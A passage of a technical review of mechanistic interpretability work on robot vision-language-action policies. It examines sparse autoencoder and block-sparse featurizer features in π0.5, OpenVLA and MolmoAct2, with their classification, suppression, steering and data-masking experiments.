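The onset count $o$ is the number of times the feature switches on in an episode. The relative run length $\ell$ is the average length of an active stretch, as a share of the episode's length. The activation magnitude $a$ is the feature's peak strength in the episode. The method averages these three values over the episodes in which the feature is active. Episode coverage $c$ is the share of all episodes in which the feature switches on at least once.

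In a 160-frame episode of the soup task, a feature that is active for 16 frames around the grasp and 16 around the release has two onsets and a relative run length of 16/160, or 0.1. A feature that switches on in frame 9 and stays on until frame 152 has one onset and a relative run length of 0.9. Swann and colleagues expect general features to show the first pattern, responding in bursts to events such as grasps. They expect memorised features to show the second, staying active throughout a particular scene.

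### From 30 labels to thousands of features

To turn the four numbers into a label, they first classified some features by eye. They picked candidates from a heatmap of one random episode, then searched the whole dataset for the episodes where each candidate was most strongly active. A feature counted as general if its bursts coincided with the same kind of event across episodes. It counted as memorised if it stayed active throughout its top episodes and those episodes came from at most about two visual scenes. They left out ambiguous cases.

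For each dataset, they then fitted a logistic regression to 30 labelled features from one layer, 15 of each kind. The result for LIBERO is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar \ell\,),$$

where the bars mark averages over episodes. Take the feature with two short bursts, and suppose it appears in 99% of episodes with an average magnitude of 1. The sum is −4.20 + 3.78 + 1.78 + 0.52 − 0.04 = 1.84, and the probability is 0.86. If the feature with one long run has the same magnitude but appears in only 1% of episodes, the sum is −4.20 + 1.89 + 0.02 + 0.52 − 0.32 = −2.09, and the probability is 0.11. The onset count alone accounts for almost half of the difference between the two sums.

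### Features that follow the phases of a movement

Four of the features the method finds on LIBERO, all from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, are each active in more than 99% of episodes.

| Feature | When it is active | P(general) |
|---|---|---|
| F128, pre-grasp alignment | While the gripper is above the target, rising as the object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's image | 0.92 |
| F1129, grasp and place | At the grasp and again at the placement: two bursts for one object, four for two | 0.91 |
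| F1902, transport | Between those two bursts, rising roughly linearly as the gripper nears the goal | 0.89 |
| F445, task completion | As the gripper nears the final goal, and more weakly at an earlier placement | 0.58 |

In a pick-and-place task, the features become active in a recognisable order (align, grasp, carry, place), with F445 near the end. This is the closest the backbone comes to a list of motion primitives, and the features clearly do well on recurrence and timing. But their names may be too specific. F1129 responds to both grasping and placing, so it may represent something common to both, such as a change in the gripper. F128 sometimes becomes active again after the placement if the arm is again vertically aligned with the object, which suggests that it represents a spatial relation rather than a stage of the task.

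The DROID version of π0.5 has similar features in much more varied scenes. F586 is active during pinch grasps of thin objects such as plate edges, sugar packets and towels, and about half as strong during wider grasps of cans and blocks. F399 resembles F1129 but has less precise boundaries. F165 is active when the target is visible between the gripper's open jaws, although it also responds early in some episodes when the gripper passes over an object. F158 marks transitions between phases, and switched on 16 times in an episode where the robot moved eight bottles.

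Swann and colleagues saw features in the action expert that were active in separate phases of a task, separated by grasps. They interpret these features as motion primitives that represent characteristic directions of motion. The pattern appeared in both versions of the policy, even though one outputs gripper poses and the other joint positions. The evidence is heatmaps of single episodes, and their published counts of general features for π0.5 cover only the backbone.

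They also asked whether these features come from robot training or from the image encoder. They compared the features with those of an autoencoder trained on the activations of SigLIP, which had never processed robot data. Its heatmap was much denser and showed no clear links to events, so they concluded that the event-related features emerge during robot training. A better control would be layer 5 of the vision-language model before robot training, since SigLIP differs from that layer in both architecture and training data.

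Steering with F128 and F1902 changed the robot's behaviour in line with their names, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone. But Swann and colleagues report that steering with many features that had an equally clear pattern had little or unpredictable effect.

### Most features are interpretable, but few are general

To estimate how many features a person can make sense of, the researchers sampled 20 features from each of six layers across both policies. They judged 95 of the 120 (79%) interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity consistently matched a recognisable event or visual state. In layer 5 of π0.5 on LIBERO, they judged 18 of the 20 interpretable.

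The classifier labels far fewer features as general:

| Policy and dataset | Layers | Active features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | Backbone layer 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 1.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | Four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | Backbone layer 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 5.1% |
| π0.5, DROID | Four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Layer 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 0.45% |
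| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 0.45% |

These results don't conflict, because "active whenever the robot is at this table" is a valid interpretation even though it doesn't describe a movement. The judgements themselves are open to doubt, since a person who looks for a common theme in ten clips will often find one. Asking raters to compare real sets of clips with randomly assembled ones would show how often that happens. Swann and colleagues have made such checks possible by publishing an online browser for all 2,048 features of the LIBERO layer.

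They interpret the table as showing that larger and more varied training data produce a larger share of general features. This is plausible, but the three datasets provide only limited evidence for it. The LIBERO-Goal figures come from a different policy, so comparing them with the others can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of that policy's fine-tuning data. It names a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, but describes the fine-tuning data as LIBERO-Goal, which is where the activations come from. The only remaining comparison is between the two datasets used with π0.5, and each uses a different classifier.

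### How far the classifier determines the count

The DROID classifier has the weights −1.78 (constant), 0.74 (onsets), 2.36 (coverage), 0.35 (magnitude) and −1.04 (run length). Swann and colleagues sensibly explain the difference by saying that appearing in many episodes is better evidence of generality when the episodes vary a lot. But the different weights mean that the same behaviour can receive different labels.

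F1939, their own example of a misclassified feature, shows this. It is active once near the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, regardless of scene and task, and seems to represent the arm's home position. Its magnitude is 0.037 and its relative run length is 0.127. The LIBERO classifier gives it a 0.27 probability of being general and labels it memorised. Given the same four numbers, the DROID classifier would give it 0.64 and label it general. Some of the rise from 32 to 104 general features could therefore come from the change of classifier.

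With the LIBERO weights, a feature with a single short burst and a magnitude near zero has at most a 0.38 probability of being general, even if it is active in every episode. Anything that happens exactly once per episode therefore counts as memorised, unless the feature's magnitude is far higher than that of F1939. But a feature with three short bursts in 1% of the episodes gets 0.81, so it would count as general although it appears in only about 17 of the 1,693 episodes.

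DROID has the opposite problem with events that are rare but meaningful. F1381 is active when the robot grasps a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass, paper or plastic. It is active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instruction mentions a lid, and in 336 others, such as episodes where the robot opens a pot. But its coverage is only 0.226, and it stays active for nearly the whole episode, so the classifier gives it a score of 0.18. Swann and colleagues conclude from such cases that their counts are probably too low.

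The 30 labels are not enough to determine how large the error is. In leave-one-out tests, where the classifier predicts each label after training on the other 29, it got all 30 right on LIBERO and 29 on DROID. These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because the labellers had excluded ambiguous features and had consulted the same metrics the classifier uses. Even with independent labels, zero errors in 30 would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%. At that rate, the classifier would mislabel about 200 of the 2,044 features in layer 5, far more than the 32 it called general.

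Some features don't fit either category. One DROID feature, F322, is most active when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office, but it also responds more weakly to chess boards elsewhere. The classifier must label it as memorised or general, though it could be a memorised office scene that similar scenes weakly activate, or a general chess feature that responds most strongly in that office.

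### Shared scenes and the meaning of "memorised"

The 40 LIBERO tasks in this dataset take place in only about 20 scenes, and all ten LIBERO-Object tasks share one. Suppose π0.5 had a feature for a movement that only those ten tasks need. They supply 454 of the 1,693 episodes, so the feature's coverage could not exceed 27%. If it fired in one short burst per episode at a low magnitude, the classifier would give it a probability of about 0.13. A human labeller might also call it memorised because all its top episodes show the same table, even if the feature would work at any table. With this dataset, nobody can tell whether such a feature responds to the movement or to the scene.

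A feature that does recognise a scene isn't necessarily evidence of memorised movement either. The autoencoder receives an average over all tokens, most of which come from the camera images. Much of an image stays the same throughout an episode, so the autoencoder can efficiently use some features to represent the constant part. Even a policy that worked perfectly in every new kitchen would have to represent what each kitchen looks like. The number of SigLIP features the classifier labels as memorised would be a useful baseline, because SigLIP wasn't trained on robot episodes and can't have memorised them.

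The label "general" is similarly limited because the activations come from the datasets used for fine-tuning, so high coverage shows only that a feature recurs in familiar scenes. To test transfer, researchers could exclude some scenes from both the policy's fine-tuning and the autoencoder's training, then check whether F128 still activates above the target in those scenes.

Mai and colleagues show how much the share depends on the method. They compared ordinary VLAs with policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. They added three metrics to the existing four: whether a feature's direction resembles later activations, how long the feature usually stays active, and how well it predicts the next actions. They divided features into memorised ones, "reactive" ones that follow the current state or phase in many episodes, and "predictive" ones that carry information about what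 comes next.

In π0.5, they classed 64.1% of visual-stream features and 44.4% of action-stream features as memorised. Swann and colleagues' corresponding figure is 97.4%, over four backbone layers on LIBERO. The two studies used different layers, autoencoders and labels, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. In X-VLA, the memorised share was 99.4% in the visual stream and 36.5% in the action stream, which fits the idea that many "memorised" features represent what the scene looks like. But the action-stream percentages are based on only 529 active features in X-VLA and 242 in π0.5.

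The new labels are no more reliable than the old ones. Mai and colleagues inspected 45 features per policy, and for π0.5 they marked 13 as uncertain. They call their labels weak annotations rather than ground truth. The share of features labelled as memorised therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was produced, and comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

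### Longer fine-tuning and knowledge insulation

If the metrics measured how general a policy is, engineers could use them to monitor generality during training without running the robot. Swann and colleagues tested this idea on π0.5, whose original training included more than 10,000 hours of data from many robots. As they fine-tuned it on DROID for longer, they saw the features' average coverage fall and their relative run length rise, both of which they associate with memorisation.

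They compared these checkpoints with a model trained by knowledge insulation. In ordinary fine-tuning, errors in the action expert's output also change the backbone. Knowledge insulation prevents this and instead trains the backbone to predict discrete action tokens, so it keeps more of what it learned earlier. Coverage was higher and run length lower in the insulated model.

The differences are small. The median probability of a feature being general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. In the insulated model it was 0.206. Nearly all of the decline happened before step 30,000. With the other metrics held fixed, the gap between 0.181 and 0.206 would correspond to a typical feature appearing in about 7% more of the episodes. The classifier labels the typical feature as memorised in all five models, and the median gives little information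 about how many features lie above 0.5.

The insulated model comes from a separate training run, so the comparison can't show that insulation reversed a decline in any one policy. Researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning and train several autoencoders on each checkpoint to know whether differences of 0.01 or 0.02 matter. They would also need to run the policies in new scenes, since the claim is about generalisation. Swann and colleagues say the results only weakly support using the metrics this way.

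### Events taken from the gripper's path

Jin and colleagues first define events by how the arm moves and only then examine the features, which avoids both the general-or-memorised label and the search through videos. They use an algorithm called Automatic Waypoint Extraction to pick keyframes, the smallest set of points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay within a chosen distance of the real path at every moment.

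Suppose the gripper's height in six frames is 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 cm. A straight line from the first frame to the last is at 1.8 cm in the fourth frame, 1.2 cm below the gripper. With a tolerance of 1.5 cm, the first and last frames are enough. With a tolerance of 0.5 cm, the algorithm has to add the fourth frame, where the gripper stops rising.

On LIBERO, this gave about four to seven keyframes per rollout. Jin and colleagues grouped the keyframes within each task by camera images, gripper position, whether the gripper was open, and progress through the rollout. Grouping by position alone would mix grasps with nearby releases. They kept groups that appeared in at least half of a task's rollouts, leaving 173 of 230 groups for OpenVLA and 172 of 200 for π0.5, or roughly four per task. These recurring events include approach, grasp, transport, release and withdrawal.

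The next step scores every live feature in a short window around each keyframe. The method subtracts the feature's average in the window and compares the result with three templates: a pulse at the keyframe, a step up and a step down. In a simplified example with five frames, a feature has strengths of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Subtracting the mean of 3 leaves −2, −2, 0, 2 and 2. Multiplying these entry by entry with a step-up template of −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1 and adding the products gives 8, while a pulse template of −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1 gives 0. The feature therefore appears to switch on at the keyframe. A feature with a constant strength of 10 scores 0 on every template.

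Since the events don't depend on the autoencoder, this is a fairer test of timing than searching for features first and then finding events that match them. But the events come only from the gripper's path, so the method misses a slipping object or a change of target if the path stays the same. It also forms the groups separately for each task, so grasping soup and grasping milk are two events, and the score doesn't require the same feature to respond to both.

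### What happens when ranked features are suppressed

Jin and colleagues suppressed these features one at a time to test whether the robot depends on them. They multiplied the feature's strength $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ and applied the residual edit described earlier, $h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$. Because the decoder is linear, the edit adds $(\alpha - 1)\, z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. With $\alpha = 0$, the edit subtracts $5 d_i$ if the feature's strength is 5 and changes nothing if the feature is inactive.

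The event-aligned ranking uses the templates. Two other rankings use a feature's average strength, one near events (window mean) and the other over the whole task (task mean). A fourth group contains randomly chosen live features that none of these rankings picked. The table shows the average success rate when each of the top five features on OpenVLA, or the top three on π0.5, is suppressed in separate rollouts.

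| Policy and layer | Unedited | Event-aligned | Window mean | Task mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
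| π0.5 expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

OpenVLA provides the best evidence for the templates. Suppressing event-aligned features lowered success by 19 points, and nearly all of that loss came from three of the five features. Suppressing strong features lowered success by only about 4 points. Ranking features by event alignment and ranking them by strength produced top features that overlapped by 5%.

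In π0.5's backbone, suppressing features caused no clear loss under any ranking. This doesn't contradict the steering results with F128 and F1902, which come from the same layer 5. Suppression tests whether the policy needs a feature in normal operation, while steering adds a strong extra signal that can make the robot hover or head for the goal even if the policy can manage without it.

The expert reacted so strongly to suppression that the templates made little difference. At layer 17, suppressing the event-aligned features did less damage than suppressing the features with the highest average strength. Features that are strong throughout a task contribute a lot to the activation at every moment, so zeroing one of them changes the activation more than zeroing a typical random feature. The collapse shows that the expert is sensitive to losing its dominant features. Jin and colleagues draw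 the same conclusion and don't claim that those features belong to particular events.

They also compared how much suppressing a feature harmed the task whose events were used to select it with how much it harmed other tasks. The two losses were nearly the same on both OpenVLA and the expert, which suggests that tasks within a suite share these features. This would be good evidence of recurrence if the robot had lost the same phase of each task, such as the release. A drop in success can't show this, because a robot that never begins to reach and one that drops the can both count as failures.

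On a real Mobile ALOHA arm, the researchers measured the gripper's distance from the requested object instead of task success. A fine-tuned π0.5 had to approach either red or yellow chips, and they varied the layout so that the policy could not succeed by repeating one path. Stronger suppression of selected features in layer 17 of the expert left the gripper farther from the requested chips. The effects in earlier layers were noisier. The features therefore influence how well the arm follows the instruction, but the experiment doesn't show whether they represent a colour, a place or the approach itself.

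### Redundancy and single features

Grant and colleagues removed single features in five VLAs, and often nothing happened. They had chosen the features by comparing tasks that involve a concept with tasks that don't. The score is

$$\text{score}_f = d_f \times \text{freq}_f ,$$

where $d_f$ is the difference in the feature's average strength between the two groups of tasks, divided by its standard deviation, and $\text{freq}_f$ is the share of samples in which it is among the strongest $k$. If a feature averages 3 in tasks with the concept and 1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 2, then $d_f = 1$. Active in 30% of samples, it scores 0.3. A rarer feature with $d_f = 2$ that is active in 5% of samples scores only 0.1.

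Removing one feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations. Grant and colleagues infer that the policies represent concepts redundantly, across several features. This could happen if, for example, later layers close the gripper whenever feature A or feature B is active. The policy would then still grasp with either feature removed, but not with both removed.

Removing a feature may have no effect for reasons other than redundancy. The policy may not use the feature, or it may recover when the next image arrives. The selection method may also have picked the wrong features, because it compares whole tasks rather than moments within a task. A high score for "basket" may therefore belong to a feature for the scene where most basket tasks take place. Only removing features together can distinguish redundancy from these alternatives. If removing either of two features alone does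 nothing but removing both stops the movement, the features were substitutes for each other.

The results also varied widely between architectures. At most layers of π0.5's expert and of GR00T's action layers, the success rate fell by at least 50 percentage points for at least 40% of the combinations of feature and task. In OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's expert, less than 10% of combinations had losses this large at almost every layer. Grant and colleagues found no link between this sensitivity and model width. They and Jin and colleagues agree that single features in π0.5's expert can stop the policy.

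If F1902 were the policy's only motion primitive for transport, removing it should spoil the carry but leave the alignment and grasp intact. Neither outcome fits this prediction. When removal has no effect, we can't tell whether the policy uses the feature, and when it stops the whole robot, the effect is too broad to identify a phase. For now, F1902 is better described as a reliable marker of transport that can also influence the movement. If the policy has a primitive for carrying, it may consist of several such features acting together.

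## Features that need several dimensions

Using sparse autoencoders, Swann and colleagues found features for alignment, grasping and transport that look like separate units. The gripper's position varies continuously in three dimensions, as does the direction in which the arm has to move. If a policy represents either quantity as one continuous whole, an autoencoder limited to single directions has to split it into parts, which researchers could mistake for motion primitives.

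### One curve covered by many features

A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, extends in three dimensions, but one number, the distance along the curve, is enough to identify any point on it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses this example to compare two kinds of featurizer, which are methods that rewrite activations as sums of learned units. An SAE covers the helix with many features, each active on a short stretch, while a single unit made of three directions can represent the whole curve.

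Suppose an SAE reconstructs points on a circle using eight evenly spaced directions, one at a time. Each direction then covers 45 degrees, and the squared error at the edge of that range is sin²(22.5°), or 15%, of the point's squared length. With 24 directions, the largest error is 1.7%. Two perpendicular directions used together, with positive or negative strengths, reconstruct every point exactly.

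Researchers call such shapes in activation space manifolds. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added features, up to several dozen. An autoencoder might therefore keep subdividing one common manifold instead of learning rarer features. In one of their simulations, an autoencoder with 100 million features discovered only 3 million. But when the points also varied in distance from the circle's centre, the trained autoencoders stopped subdividing early. The paper does not settle which case describes real networks.

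Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five SAE designs on a language model. The autoencoders spread quantities such as temperature or the year over many overlapping features. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains two familiar problems: training runs with different seeds can divide the curve representing a quantity differently, and steering with one feature can push the activation off that curve. Jin and colleagues found the first problem in robot policies, and Swann and colleagues found the second. Curved representations may be the cause, but neither study tested this.

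### How a block-sparse featurizer works

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) for vision models. A BSF groups its directions into blocks of $b$ and reconstructs an activation as

$$\hat x = \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g .$$

The matrix $D_g$ holds the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ strengths. The encoder computes the strengths for all blocks, keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norm $\lVert z_g \rVert$, and sets the others to zero. Each kept block retains all its strengths, including negative ones. With $b = 1$, the method is a TopK autoencoder that also allows negative strengths.

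Suppose one block has the strengths (2, 2, 1) and another has (0, 0, −2.5). Their norms are 3 and 2.5, so with $k = 1$ the BSF keeps the first block. A method that picked individual strengths by absolute value would keep the −2.5.

Fel and colleagues interpret the norm of $z_g$ in an active block as how strongly the concept is present, and the position of $z_g$ within the block as which version of it is present. If the first block represented carrying, (2, 2, 1) and (−2, 1, 2) could stand for equally strong carries in different directions. Rotating the block's directions and the strengths together leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no fixed meaning and only the shape of the cloud of points can be interpreted.

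A block's norm doesn't always show whether its feature is active. If the block represents the gripper's displacement from a central point, its norm falls to zero as the gripper passes through that point. The feature then seems to switch off, although the displacement still has a value, which is zero.

Fel and colleagues tested BSFs and an SAE on known shapes, matching each shape to one unit. The BSF units recovered 93 to 97% of the variance, and the SAE units about 53%. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a similar test with 128 shapes, in which a BSF scored 77% and an SAE 36%. Grouping the SAE's features after training raised its score to as much as 65%. The BSF still split some shapes between two blocks, and the shapes it split varied with the random seed. Some blocks also combined up to three unrelated features.

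A block is therefore not guaranteed to hold one concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used object labels to choose the starting directions of some blocks and to guide training. In a review that hid each block's source, language models gave the blocks an average coherence score of 93.4%, compared with 67.9% for blocks from BSFs that used the labels only during training. Robotics researchers could try the same with labelled grasps and releases, but they would lose the advantage of finding units that nobody has named.

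### Penalising errors that change the action

The ordinary reconstruction loss weights errors equally in all directions, which helps explain why OpenVLA could fail even when reconstructions were nearly perfect. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* therefore also trains BSFs with a loss that depends on the policy's output.

Let $e = x - \hat x$ be the reconstruction error and $g_n$ the gradient of the log-likelihood of the policy's action tokens for example $n$. To a first approximation, the error changes that log-likelihood by $e \cdot g_n$. Averaging the squares over $N$ examples gives

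$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (e \cdot g_n)^2 = e \hat F e^\top, \qquad \hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n^\top g_n .$$

The matrix $\hat F$ is the empirical Fisher matrix. By itself, this loss would ignore any error that has no first-order effect on the action, so the researchers add a small ordinary penalty and minimise the average of

$$e\,\big(\hat F / \bar\lambda + 0.25\, I\big)\, e^\top ,$$

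where $\bar\lambda$ is the mean eigenvalue of $\hat F$.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the reconstruction error was (0.48, −0.36), and the movement depended on the second coordinate minus the first. If the log-likelihood depends on the same difference, the gradient is (−1, 1) and the mean eigenvalue is 1. The penalty for the error is then 0.84² + 0.25 × 0.36, or about 0.80. An error of the same length along (1, 1) doesn't affect the difference, so its penalty is only 0.09.

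### Blocks and single directions in MolmoAct2

Most of the comparison between BSFs and SAEs uses MolmoAct2, an open-source VLA. The researchers recorded about 52 million backbone activations per layer from 45,344 DROID episodes and kept every image, text and state token separate. This makes their SAEs a stronger baseline than those of Swann and colleagues, who averaged over tokens and had far fewer activations. The standard BSF uses 21 blocks at a time, each with three directions, and the SAE uses 63 single directions, so both have 63 active coefficients. They share training data and procedure.

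For the first measure, the researchers trained linear probes on one feature at a time to predict ten quantities, such as the gripper's position and the progress of the episode. They took the best feature for each quantity and averaged the scores on held-out episodes. The BSFs scored higher than the SAEs, particularly in the middle and later layers. The second measure was how far the predicted gripper position moved when the researchers removed one feature. Removing a block moved it farther than removing an SAE feature. BSFs trained with the Fisher-weighted loss did at least as well as ordinary BSFs on both measures.

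Both measures favour blocks by construction, because a probe on a block uses three numbers instead of the one available from an SAE feature, and removing a block can delete three directions at once. Comparing each block with the best group of three SAE features would show how much of the advantage comes from the grouping.

With 16 directions per block, the strengths occupied about 5.3 dimensions on average, as estimated by stable rank. Fel and colleagues found a value near 3 for a vision model. The quantities MolmoAct2 represents may have more dimensions than those in the vision model, or its blocks may combine more unrelated features.

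### Redirecting a reach

A more practical test is whether editing a few features can send the arm to a different object. The researchers placed two objects, such as a banana and an apple, at opposite ends of a table and told MolmoAct2 to pick up one. They then edited its activations so that the first predicted action chunk would move the arm toward the other.

The first step was to inject full activations recorded when the policy was targeting the other object. This changed the target at three places in the network. In layer 3, the activation at the noun in the instruction affects what the policy looks for. In layer 7, the activations at 63 image tokens covering the table affect where it perceives each object. In layer 23, the activation at a token from which the policy reads out the action affects where the arm should go.

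A search then looked for a small set of features with nearly the same effect. It added features until they reproduced at least 75% of the effect of full injection, then removed any that it could spare. The researchers fixed the set and tested it under new conditions. For the noun, they swapped the objects' positions; for the image tokens, they changed the instruction; and for the readout token, they used a new pair of objects. If $\Delta x$ is the change in the endpoint of the predicted movement, the recovery is

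$$R = 100\, \frac{\Delta x_{\text{edit}} \cdot \Delta x_{\text{inject}}}{\lVert \Delta x_{\text{inject}} \rVert^2} .$$

If full injection moves the endpoint 20 cm to the left and the feature edit moves it 17 cm to the left and 6 cm forward, the recovery is 85%, because only the leftward movement counts.

The results below are averages over 52 held-out comparisons, each with six random seeds. The strengths column triples the number of blocks.

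| Place of the edit | Featurizer | Features | Strengths | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, layer 3 | BSF | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8% |
| | Fisher-weighted BSF | 2.56 | 7.7 | 78.9% |
| | SAE | 3.50 | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Image tokens, layer 7 | BSF | 20.40 | 61.2 | 84.6% |
| | Fisher-weighted BSF | 16.33 | 49.0 | 88.3% |
| | SAE | 36.25 | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Readout token, layer 23 | BSF | 1.00 | 3.0 | 99.7% |
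| | Fisher-weighted BSF | 1.08 | 3.2 | 83.9% |
| | SAE | 1.00 | 1.0 | 98.2% |

The search found a working set in 50 of the 52 comparisons for the Fisher-weighted BSF at the noun, and in all 52 for the other methods.

The BSFs needed fewer features than the SAE at the noun and the image tokens, but the SAE needed fewer strengths everywhere. At the image tokens, the SAE also reproduced more of the effect, 97.3% with about 36 features against 84.6% with about 20 blocks. The case for blocks therefore depends on each block being one meaningful unit, which would make 20 blocks easier to understand than 36 separate features. Otherwise, the BSF edit is larger and transfers less well.

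At the readout token, one SAE direction worked almost as well as a three-dimensional block, probably because the test only required the arm to choose between two ends of a table, a choice that a single direction can represent. Targets spread across the table and at different heights would test whether the block represents a position in space.

The researchers next ran the robot in closed loop, applying the edit at the noun throughout each episode. They asked it to put one object in a basket while the edit redirected it to another. They ran ten trials in each direction for each of three object pairs, with new positions in every trial.

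| Featurizer | Features on average | Went for the other object | Grasped it | Put it in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSF | 2.3 | 60 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| SAE | 2.5 | 53 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 45 of 60 |

The BSF completed more trials than the SAE in all six directions. The largest gap was from towel to mouse, where the BSF completed eight trials and the SAE four. All ten trials in a direction use the same features, so the table effectively compares six feature sets per method. The BSF edits also changed about seven strengths on average, while the SAE edits changed 2.5. An SAE edit with seven features would show whether the BSF did better because of its grouping or because it changed more of the activation.

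In both closed-loop conditions, the edit changed which object the robot picked up, much as changing the noun in the instruction would. It did not replace a grasp with a push or change the path along which the robot carried the object. The image and readout edits have not yet been tried in closed loop, where they would have to follow the objects as the camera image changes.

### Tracing failure recovery to the training data

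Features can also help researchers find the demonstrations that taught a policy a particular behaviour. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* tests this with F1515, a three-dimensional block in layer 9 of π0.5's backbone. The block becomes active when the gripper has missed an object and the robot is correcting the mistake.

The researchers labelled 81 moments of recovery and 25 successful grasps in their own rollouts. F1515 was active in 56 of the recovery moments and in none of the successful grasps. They then searched DROID for periods of at least two frames in which the block was strongly active across many tokens. The search flagged 4,866 of 74,604 episodes (6.5%), and the flagged periods lasted a median of 1.1 seconds.

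They fine-tuned the base version of π0.5 on DROID but set the training loss to zero for every 16-action chunk that overlapped a flagged period. The policy therefore never learned to copy those actions, while the rest of each episode stayed in the training data. This masked 1.38% of the action tokens. Four comparison policies masked about as many, using other ways to choose the frames:

- random choice from episodes that F1515 had not flagged;
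- a single direction that separates recovery from other moments (difference of means);
- similarity to the labelled examples (nearest neighbours);
- an estimate of how much each training frame affects the policy's recovery actions (influence).

To test recovery, the researchers closed the gripper by hand before it reached the object and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The policies have no memory, so a closed, empty gripper gives them much the same input as a missed grasp. The researchers measured ordinary task performance in 20 separate trials without interference.

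| Masked data | Time to reopen | Success without interference | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 s | 90% | 12.13 s |
| Random | 4.34 s | 100% | 10.15 s |
| Difference of means | 5.01 s | 65% | 17.49 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.45 s | 100% | 12.82 s |
| Influence | 5.74 s | 100% | 11.12 s |
| F1515 | 12.93 s | 100% | 11.79 s |

Masking the F1515 frames delayed reopening far more than any alternative and did not visibly harm the ordinary task. The robot still reopened its gripper after 13 seconds, so it had not lost the ability to recover, although the abstract describes the behaviour as removed. The size of the delay is uncertain because the paper's table gives the times above for 15 trials, while its text gives an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds in five trials.

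The experiment is good evidence that F1515 marks a recurring event. The researchers identified the block in a handful of rollouts of one kind of task, and it then located frames in a large, varied dataset that affected the expected behaviour. It is less clear how many of the flagged periods contain real failures, though checking a random sample by hand would give an estimate. All the policies shared one training seed, so the results do not show how much the reopening time varies between training runs.

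The experiment also doesn't show that this application needs a block. Several SAE features cover different parts of F1515's cone-shaped cloud of points, and the researchers did not test masking with those features, separately or together. The difference-of-means and nearest-neighbour methods used activations averaged over tokens, while F1515 came from individual tokens, which may explain part of its lead.

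### Whether the phases of a movement are discrete

A single block could combine a discrete unit with continuous parameters. In a block for carrying, the norm would rise when the gripper closes on the can and fall when the gripper releases it, and the position within the block would encode the direction to the basket. Dynamic movement primitives and Li and colleagues' movement vocabulary also combine a fixed form with continuous adjustments.

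*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* does not report a carrying block like this. Its examples represent objects, the gripper's opening and position, the camera's viewpoint, and signs of a missed grasp. One block in π0.5 follows the gripper's position even though the policy receives joint angles. However, the plotted points come from a single episode, in which position and elapsed time are hard to separate. The featurizers also cover only the backbones. Swann and colleagues saw features for separate phases in π0.5's action expert, so that would be the natural place to look for a carrying block.

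Alternatively, an SAE might make phases look separate when they are not. This seems to have happened with curves in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Individual neurons and SAE features each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, so they look like separate detectors, but Fel and colleagues found one block that covers all orientations. The alignment and transport features in π0.5 could similarly be two parts of one curve that represents progress through the task. This explanation fits the feature that is active at both the grasp and the placement less well, because those two moments are far apart in the task.

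Separate states can also be mistaken for one continuous feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate with days. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between the days carry meaning. They moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Activations from ordinary text left the gaps mostly empty. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. A block would hold the whole circle and could make it look continuous.

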